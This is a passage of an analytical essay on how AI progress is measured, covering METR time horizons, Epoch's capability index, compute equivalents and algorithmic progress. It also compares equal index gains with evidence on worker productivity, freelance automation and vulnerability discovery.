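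*BRIDGE* (2026) found a straighter relation. It estimated task difficulties from model results alone, then fitted a straight line relating them to the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to tasks 2.26 times as long. But *BRIDGE* also used METR's tasks for this step, and because it fitted only a straight line, it wouldn't have found a flat stretch.

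### Whether an hour is a better unit than a point

A time horizon has a true zero, and readers can understand an hour of work without knowing a reference model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But how long a task takes depends on who does it. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire. METR thinks they probably take longer than professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs. If those professionals took a fifth of the time, GPT-5's horizon would be 27 minutes instead of 2 hours 17 minutes.

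METR calculates task lengths by averaging only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Changes like these don't affect the doubling time if they multiply every task's length by the same factor. They would affect it if, for example, METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test with the public data.

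#### Linear or logarithmic

It is harder to say whether a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain between them is larger than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. The same is true whenever the horizon more than doubles, so on a linear reading each upgrade of that size outweighs all earlier progress combined.

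On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, or about 6 ECI points, which is much closer to most people's impression of the two models. Psychology also offers an argument for taking logarithms. Studies of how long people take on tests often find that a more able person is faster by a constant multiple, and that a person's time rises exponentially as questions get harder for them. If this holds for METR's tasks, steady gains in AI ability will appear as exponential growth in the horizon because human working times rise exponentially with difficulty.

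The main reply is that employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do two-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks can replace twice as much paid work each time it succeeds. In that sense, the linear scale for task length is the one that matters, and Opus 4.6 may have been more than a modest upgrade.

Pay doesn't always reflect task length. METR points out that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. An employer would pay the same for either, but the second requires a horizon 1,000 times as long. METR also warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in most jobs, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers.

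Results outside such tasks are weaker. The November report included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons converted from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the converted horizon for the best models on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

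Much of this gap comes from the conversion. METR's 27 hours in November was a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is typically about a seventh as long, or roughly 4 hours. OpenAI's internal horizon is 133 times shorter than the 50% figure but about 20 times shorter than the 80% figure. A factor of 20 is still large, and it supports Naam's point that messy real work is much harder for models than benchmark tasks of the same length.

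### Months behind the frontier

Months are the most popular unit for comparing companies or countries. A trend line through the leading models from April 2024 to early 2026 rises by about 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 a month, so

months behind = ( leader's score − model's score ) / 1.25

One ECI point is worth 0.8 months. A model at 164 is 10 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which makes it 8 months behind. The zero and unit of the ECI cancel out, so a mistake like Anthropic's mix-up of the two Sonnets wouldn't change the answer. The choice of trend does:

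| Trend | ECI points a year | Months for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 0.55 units a year | 13 | 9 |
| Leading models, April 2024 to early 2026 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 19 | 6 |

The number of months a model is behind also depends on the date of the comparison. On 8 November 2026 the highest score was GPT-6 Astra's 169, so a model at 164 was four months behind. Claude Fable 5.2 came out the next day, and the same model was then eight months behind. Measuring from a trend line avoids such jumps, but the leading model can then be ahead of the frontier. A line that starts at GPT-5 and rises by 15 points a year reaches about 169 in November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was four months ahead of it.

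Another method is to look up when a leading model first reached the score. A model at 150 matches GPT-5, released in August 2025, so in November 2026 it is 15 months behind. Dividing the 24-point gap by 1.25 points per month gives 19 months instead. The look-up uses only the order of the scores, so its result stays the same under any order-preserving transformation of the index. Division assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. However, the look-up works only for scores that some leading model has already reached, and its answers are uneven because new records come at irregular intervals.

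Horizons can be converted into months in the same way, and the choice of trend has an even larger effect. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives three doubling times, and *METR Time Horizons* gives yearly growth before 2024 and in early 2026. For a model whose horizon is a tenth of the leader's, they imply:

| Trend | Growth in horizons | Months behind |
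|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | about 3 times a year | 25 |
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | doubling every 210 days | 23 |
| 2024 | doubling every 185 days | 20 |
| 2025 | doubling every 135 days | 15 |
| Early 2026 | about 10 times a year | 12 |

AI progress sped up in 2024 on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, so a lag in months can shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. If the leaders sped up from 15 to 19 ECI points a year, a company that stayed 10 points behind them would go from 8 months behind to about 6.

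The time needed to catch up also depends on the follower's speed, so it can differ from the number of months behind. If the leader gains 15 points a year and the follower gains 20, a follower that starts 10 points, or 8 months, behind takes two years to catch up.

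## Converting index points into training compute

A gap in months depends on how fast the leading companies are moving. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, more closely reflects the resources needed for a gain. The compute equivalent of a gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow, with methods unchanged, to produce it. For the 20 ECI points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the most detailed method gives a factor of about 150, but reasonable values for one number in the formula give factors from about 20 to more than 1,000.

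### The equation

Ho and colleagues relate ability to compute by

ability = k × ln( training compute ) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the methods, meaning both algorithms and training data. The slope k is the ability that a model gains when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) and the methods stay the same. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability. If two models share the same b, subtracting one equation from the other leaves only k and the ratio of their compute, so

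compute equivalent = e^( gain in ability / k )

To estimate k, researchers need to know the training compute of models of different sizes that were trained with the same recipe. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three model families, all versions of Meta's freely downloadable Llama, with four models in each. The slopes were 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and the average was 0.168.

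The 20 ECI points are about 0.84 units on Ho and colleagues' original scale. Dividing 0.84 by the average slope of 0.168 gives 5, which corresponds to an increase in training compute of e^5, or about 150 times. A slope of 0.20 gives 70 times, and a slope of 0.12 gives 1,100 times. The average depends heavily on Llama 3.1. Without it, the average would be 0.19 and the increase about 80 times. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of Llama 3.1's low slope, which they couldn't explain, but they had no strong reason to leave it out.

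Ho and colleagues also fitted one line through every model with a compute estimate, whatever its methods, and got a slope of 0.22. This fit uses many more models, but its slope is biased upwards. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the gains from methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) fits the same kind of line to Epoch AI's data and gets 6.5 ECI points for each factor of e, or about 0.27 on the original scale, with the same upward bias.

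| Models behind the slope | k | ECI points per tenfold compute | Compute equivalent of 1 point | Compute equivalent of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 6.6 | 1.42× | 1,100× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 9.2 | 1.28× | 150× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 9.9 | 1.26× | 110× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 11.0 | 1.23× | 70× |
| All models, Ho and colleagues | 0.22 | 12.1 | 1.21× | 45× |
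| All models, Cunningham and colleagues | 0.27 | 15.0 | 1.17× | 22× |

Errors in the index also become multiplicative errors in estimated compute. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro is 6.9 points wide, which corresponds to a 5.6-fold range in training compute at the average Llama slope.

### How fast methods improve

Once k is known, each model's b is its ability minus k × ln(compute). Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones (explained below), Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by k (0.168) and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year developers needed about 6 times less compute to reach the same ability. Estimates of this factor based on the three families range from 1 to 50. At a fixed amount of compute, better methods would add about 0.3 units of ability a year, or 7 ECI points.

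The historical growth of compute is only a weak check on the estimate, because b is defined as whatever compute doesn't explain. Frontier models gained 0.55 units a year in total. Subtracting b leaves 0.25 for compute, which at a slope of 0.168 means that compute grew 4.5 times a year. This matches the growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But Llama 2's slope implies growth of 4.3 times a year, and Llama 3.1's implies 3.5 times. Compute and methods improved together, so the trend over time gives little evidence about which slope is right.

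Later estimates haven't narrowed the range:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same ability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× (1× to 50×) | Llama slopes |
| Ho and colleagues, one line for all models | 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×) | Slope of 0.22 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 60× | Cheapest model at each score on Artificial Analysis' index |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10× (2× to 50×) | Judgement from all the evidence |
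| Gundlach, 2026 | 1.6× | Algorithms only, with data and model size fixed |

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The paper takes a score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measures how quickly the requirement fell. For any one score, this uses only the order of the models, so uneven steps on the index don't affect the result, but the estimates are noisy. The 60 is an average over several scores, using weights that the analyst chose. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the median was 16 times a year, and one score level gave 30,000.

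Ho and colleagues had the same problem when they used a similar method as a check. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar ability and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that rate would cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and finds a much lower rate. Better training data probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look different enough for that, but developers have also moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written training text. Ho and colleagues' b includes this improvement,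 while Gundlach's figure excludes it.

### Reasoning training and longer answers

The formula has one term for compute, but developers now use compute in three ways. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, usually after long written reasoning. The model also uses compute each time it answers, and more when it reasons for longer.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which was probably derived from GPT-4o through reasoning training. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about 9. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models,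 it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of 10, although the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half of the gain on a log scale came from reasoning training and half from longer answers.

A model can therefore have several compute equivalents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 4.4 ECI points higher with extended reasoning than without it. At the average Llama slope, that gain corresponds to 3 times more training compute, even though both scores come from the same trained model.

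Training compute can also fall while the score rises. GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, which corresponds to about 28 times the compute. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less. In its illustrative example, new techniques let a developer spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training to match the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million.

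The philosopher Toby Ord estimated exchange rates between the three kinds of compute. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, read them from charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more compute on answers raised scores on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more on reinforcement learning raised them from 33% to 66%, which is half as much in log-odds. The same gain would therefore take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Combining this with earlier estimates for pre-training, Ord suggests that these three increases are worth about the same:

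- 100 times more pre-training
- 1,000 times more compute for answers
- 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first because it used so little compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The capability gained from doubling total training compute therefore depends on what the developer uses the added compute for.

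Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against relying on the 10,000 figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, the slopes are based on a few points, and in published experiments one reinforcement-learning algorithm had more than twice the slope of another. Those experiments were much smaller than o1's training, but they make it plausible that the exchange rate has improved since o1.

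### Distillation and slopes that change with scale

In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI points out that distillation doesn't behave like an improvement in methods, although it looks like a large one because compute estimates usually count only the small model's training. In the equation, a higher b raises ability at every level of compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it doesn't let a developer whose largest training run was 10^25 FLOP get a better model from another run of that size.

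Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis for this reason. Including these models, and adding the Qwen 2.5 family with a slope of 0.15, lowered the yearly rate only from 6 times to 5 times. But companies often don't disclose distillation, and Ho and colleagues think even o3 may be partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

The equation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, but experiments suggest that some help more in larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023, measured in logarithms, to two changes of this kind, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount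 of training data. This figure extrapolates from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to 10^23, so it is suggestive at best.

If k rises as methods improve, the compute equivalent of a gain depends on which methods we hold fixed. For example, if k was 0.16 with old methods and is 0.20 with new ones, a gain that takes 100 times more compute with the new methods would take 316 times more with the old ones.

### Effective compute

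Forecasters often combine compute and methods into "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If developers spend 4 times more compute and their methods are 3 times more efficient, effective compute has grown 12 times. In terms of the equation,

effective compute = training compute × e^( (b − b₀) / k ) = e^( (ability − b₀) / k )

where b₀ is the quality of some reference set of methods. The right-hand side contains no training compute at all. When someone derives effective compute from an index, it is the index score on another scale, and it adds no information except the assumed k.

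The estimated growth in effective compute depends heavily on the choice of k. A trend of 15 ECI points a year means that effective compute grows 43-fold a year at the average Llama slope and 10-fold a year at Cunningham and colleagues' slope. Counting the inputs can't settle which k to use, because the result depends on how fast methods improve. If compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold. If methods improve 10-fold, it grows 40- to 50-fold.

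The slope also affects claims about AI speeding up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without extra people or compute if each ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%, which is 1 divided by their slope of 6.5 points for each factor of e. The average Llama slope of 4 points would raise the threshold to 25%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% per point, below both thresholds.

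When people say that one model has "ten times" the effective compute of another, the multiple refers to a hypothetical training run. It doesn't mean the model is ten times as capable, even though effective compute has a true zero. Epoch AI notes that for very large factors the hypothetical run may be purely fictional, because there isn't enough text to train on.

### One GPT generation as a unit

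OpenAI increased pre-training compute by about 100 times with each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so forecasters sometimes use "a GPT generation" to mean a 100-fold increase in compute. That increase corresponds to 18 ECI points at the average Llama slope and 30 at Cunningham and colleagues' slope. GPT-5 is 24 to 28 points above GPT-4, depending on the version of GPT-4, which is more than a generation by the first slope and slightly less than one by the second, but it isn't a generation ahead in actual compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training compute to continue the trend, far more than it had.

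The unit also leaves out progress in methods between releases. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3. If methods improved threefold each year over that period, effective compute grew about 2,000-fold, while physical compute grew about 100-fold. A forecast of "two more generations" could therefore mean a factor of 10,000 or of 4 million, unless its author says which kind of compute it counts.

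The index also doesn't clearly support treating generations as equal steps. If the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was half as large as the next one, it was 12 to 14 ECI points. At the average Llama slope, the extra compute alone should have added 18 points. Either GPT-3's index score is wrong, or the slope was lower then.

### Intelligence as the logarithm of resources

In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is approximately the logarithm of what its developer spends on building and operating it, counting mainly training compute, data and the compute used to generate answers.

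The claim could be a definition. If intelligence just means the logarithm of effective resources, then equal steps in intelligence correspond to equal multiples of resources by convention, and the claim can't be wrong.

Ho and colleagues found that ability on the ECI rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI fits the ECI without any compute data, so the relationship could have been curved, which gives the finding some support as a claim about this index. But the straight line depends on the spacing of the index, and an order-preserving transformation such as squaring every ability would bend it.

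Time horizons make the problem concrete. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting ability into a horizon multiplies ability by 3.69 and takes the exponential. Putting k × ln(compute) in place of ability, with k at 0.168, gives

horizon ∝ compute^0.62

With methods unchanged, ten times more compute adds 9 points to a model's ECI score and multiplies its time horizon by about 4. From the same two fitted lines, someone could use the ECI to argue that returns to compute diminish sharply, since each further 9 points takes ten times as much compute as the last, or use time horizons to argue that 100 times more compute lets a model complete tasks 17 times as long. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* lists the returns to scale among the questions that nobody can answer without a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in ability.

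## Comparing equal index gains with their effects at work and in the economy

A model that goes from 130 to 140 on the ECI gains ten points, as does one that goes from 160 to 170. People who plan budgets, jobs or security want to know whether these gains have equal effects outside the benchmarks. The available evidence suggests that the effect of a ten-point gain varies several-fold, depending on the work, how people use the model and the unit used to measure the effect.

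### How to test it

Testing whether equal index gains have equal effects requires an outcome with its own unit, such as minutes per task, dollars or accepted pieces of work. Researchers could randomly assign people to models scoring 130, 150 and 170, give everyone the same tasks, and compare the effect of the first 20 points with that of the next 20. Random assignment matters because keen and skilled workers tend to adopt new models first. The outcome also can't be one of the benchmarks in the index, or the comparison would be partly circular.

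Even in a perfect experiment, whether equal index gains have equal effects depends on the unit used to measure those effects. Suppose each step up the index cuts the time for a 60-minute task by 20%, first to 48 minutes and then to 38.4. The percentage saving is the same at each step, but the time saved falls from 12 minutes to 9.6. Meanwhile, the number of tasks a worker can finish in an eight-hour day rises from 8 to 10 and then to 12.5, a gain of 2 tasks followed by a gain of 2.5.

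The experiment would also need roughly 20,000 people to have a good chance of showing that one step cuts task time by 5% and the other by 10%. This assumes that people's times on the same task typically differ by a factor of two and that each person does one task.

### How much faster professionals work with better models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) came closest to this design. Merali randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or no AI. The tasks, such as revising a financial report or analysing an experiment, took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7.

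Having any model raised earnings per minute by 81% before bonuses. Differences between models were much smaller, with each year of model progress cutting task time by about 8%, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. Leading models gained 13 to 15 ECI points a year, so a ten-point gain corresponded to a time saving of about 5% to 6%. This may overstate the effect of a better model alone, because Merali coded people without AI as having a model from November 2022. The yearly estimate therefore includes some of the gain from having any model.

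The estimate based on training compute is similar but much less certain. A tenfold increase in compute, which adds about 9 ECI points at the average Llama slope, cut task time by about 6%. If compute made no difference, a result at least that strong would occur about three times in ten.

The effect depended on the type of work. A year of progress saved 10.7% of the time on analytical tasks but only 4.8% on tasks that required several tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The 4.8% saving was statistically indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because participants had only a text chatbot. In an earlier experiment with 300 translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that ten times more compute made them 12.3% faster, about twice the effect on the consultants, analysts and managers. Gains were four times larger for the less skilled translators.

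Merali also graded the models' own answers to the analytical tasks. Ten times more compute added about half a grade, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people working without AI. But people working with a model averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, because their edits improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. A gain of about nine index points therefore raised the grade by half a grade if the employer used the model's answer unedited, but did not raise it if a typical participant edited the answer first.

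Merali used these results to project a 20% rise in US productivity over ten years. The formula multiplies the share of work exposed to AI (19.9%) by the average gain on that work (175%) and by labour's share of costs (57%). The 175% assumes that the 8% yearly saving continues. If models stopped improving, the 81% gain from today's AI would give a 9% rise in the same formula, so nearly half of the projection doesn't depend on future index gains.

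### METR's trials with software developers

METR had developers list tasks from projects they already worked on, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which score between 130 and 136 on the ECI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

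METR started a second trial in August 2025, the month GPT-5 (ECI 150) came out. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (95% interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

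Taken at face value, the returning developers went from 1.19 times the unaided time to 0.82 times, a 31% reduction for about 15 index points, or around four times Merali's saving per point. But Becker and colleagues call the new data very weak evidence for the size of the change. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. This removes the work on which AI probably helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

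In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These differences within one trial are as large as the effect one would hope to detect from a ten-point gain on the index.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which all participants had eight hours to speed up the same model-training script, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Epoch AI scores Opus 4.6 at about 156 and Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, at 164 to 166, so Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 are probably no more than ten points apart.

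A ten-point gain near 160 therefore cut task time by about 45% in METR's pilot, while a ten-point gain lower on the scale cut it by 5% or 6% in Merali's experiment. These results don't show that high points are worth eight times as much as low ones, because the work also differed. METR's participants had one task, of a kind that suits AI agents well because the agents can measure the speed of each attempt, while Merali's used a chatbot for short office tasks. Separating the effect of height on the scale from that of the kind of work would require testing weaker models on the same task.

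Surveys cover a longer period but rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which were wrong in the first trial. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. March 2025 falls within the period when METR measured a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

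### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 paid projects that people had already completed, mostly freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animated adverts, architectural drawings and data analyses. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the total cost was $143,991. The agent gets the original brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

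Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists rates for 15 systems. The table pairs five of them with approximate ECI scores:

| Model | ECI | Automation rate | Accepted projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145 | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154 | 1.3% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 156 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | at most about 166 | 15.8% | 38 |

The 11-point gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Opus 4.6 added 8 accepted projects, and the gain of about 10 points from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 added 28. In log-odds the two gains are almost equal, at 1.6 and 1.5, as the ECI formula predicts. Clients pay for finished projects, though, and the second gain added more than three times as many.

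The comparison is rough. With two successes in 240, Gemini 2.5 Pro's true rate could be from about 0.2% to 3%. The testing conditions also improved. Early agents had an hour and a $30 budget for each project. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, a $150 budget, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its work. These changes probably account for some of the 28 extra projects.

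For the same update, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on earlier models. On newer models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge ranked the models well but got the distances between them badly wrong. The update also found that models did no worse on projects that had taken the freelancer longer, so time horizons measured on software tasks are a poor guide to this kind of work.

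GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, covers 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for a customer. Each takes a professional about seven hours. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, but no client or employer has paid for either. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the top score in February 2026 at 74% wins or ties, for GPT-5.2 Pro. The top RLI score that month was 4%. GPT-5.2 itself scored 71% on GDPval at a high reasoning setting and 2.5% on the RLI at a medium one.

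One model can therefore score near the top of one measure of useful work and near the bottom of another. Suppose that ten index points add 1.4 to the log-odds on both tests, about what the RLI results suggest. Starting from GPT-5.2's scores, the first ten points would add 20 percentage points on GDPval and 7 on the RLI. The next ten would add 7 on GDPval and 20 on the RLI. Whether index points become more or less valuable as scores rise would then depend on the test.

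Brand and Burnham expect gains on these benchmarks to correspond to real usefulness, but they note that every task comes with a clear brief and no follow-up questions, and is separate from the rest of a business. They think that even if a model scored perfectly, professionals would delegate more and spend their time planning and checking, as programmers now do.

### A jump on the cyber index

Both the index and the outcome jumped with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into the Cyber ECI. On that index, the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months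 ahead.

Epoch AI then counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations had published. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The May figure may grow because organisations publish vulnerabilities some time after finding them.

Dividing one jump by the other would not show that seven months of progress triples the number of vulnerabilities found, because the index and the count measure different skills. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a flaw, while the count depends on finding flaws. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws that still separated the best models. Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models given as much money might have found many of the same flaws.

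The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there. The model had the same index score as at the other organisations, but it made almost no difference at curl because flaws it might otherwise have found had already been fixed.

The number of published vulnerabilities also doesn't measure attacks or show whether people are safer, since it can rise because defenders are repairing software faster. A fair comparison of two models would give both the same code and budget, and count the serious flaws each finds. A count of successful attacks would be closer to the harm people worry about, but it would depend even more on what attackers and defenders choose to do.

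### Why equal gains have unequal effects

Much work is useful only if all of it is right. Consider a job of 20 steps in which any mistake spoils the result, and suppose that ten index points add 0.8 to the log-odds of getting each step right, as on WeirdML:

| Index gain | Success on each step | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 1% |
| 10 points | 90% | 12% |
| 20 points | 95% | 37% |
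| 30 points | 98% | 64% |
| 40 points | 99% | 82% |
| 50 points | 99.5% | 91% |

The first ten points add 11 percentage points, the third ten add 27 and the fifth ten add 9. An employer who can't accept more than one failure in ten would get no use from the first 40 points and a great deal from the last ten. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would reach the required reliability sooner. Benchmarks also show a gap between partly right and fully right work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 77.4% on 122 professional tasks but a pass rate of only 45.9%.

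Bottlenecks shrink the effect of successive gains. If coding takes 40% of an engineer's time, doubling the speed of coding makes the whole job 1.25 times as fast. Doubling it again gives 1.43 times, and even instant coding gives only 1.67. Further gains on coding benchmarks then change little until AI also speeds up the design, review and meetings that fill the other 60%. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That increase doesn't mean they did 8 times as much research. Assuming that the new code is as good as the old, Kwa's models all imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions or conclusion.

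In some markets, a model's rank matters more than its score. If customers can switch freely and all want the best model, a company whose model leads by two points can win nearly all the sales, while a company whose model gains ten points but ends up second earns almost nothing. If every company's model gains ten points at once, market shares may not change, although customers get better models.

People also take time to change how they work. Epoch AI estimated how often contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had unusually high output in a day. The share of such days rose from 7.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 18.0% and then 25.1% in the next two quarters. If the leading models kept gaining about 4 ECI points a quarter, similar index gains accompanied rises of 11 and 7 percentage points in that share. Epoch AI says this falls short of causal evidence, partly because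 it relied on language models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Better tools and growing experience with them could also explain much of the rise.

Capability indices leave out price and speed, which determine whether a model is worth using. In Snorkel AI's results, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 passed the same 43.4% of tasks, but Kimi took 61 hours and Opus 5.5 took 177. On the RLI, Fable 5's budget of $150 per project is close to the median price of $200 for a human freelancer. A model that did the same work for $10 would have the same automation rate but be far more useful to a client.

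### Money as the scale

Since the effects are uneven, one option is to measure AI in money instead of index points. Bond and Lang did something similar when they replaced test scores with years of schooling. Money is a ratio scale, so it supports comparisons that are hard to make with an index of ability.

Mazeika and colleagues offer two such measures. Dollars earned adds up what the freelancers charged for every project that the AI completes. Autoflation measures how far AI cuts the cost of the whole set of projects, using the cheapest successful method for each:

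autoflation = 1 − ( sum of cheapest successful costs ) / ( sum of human costs )

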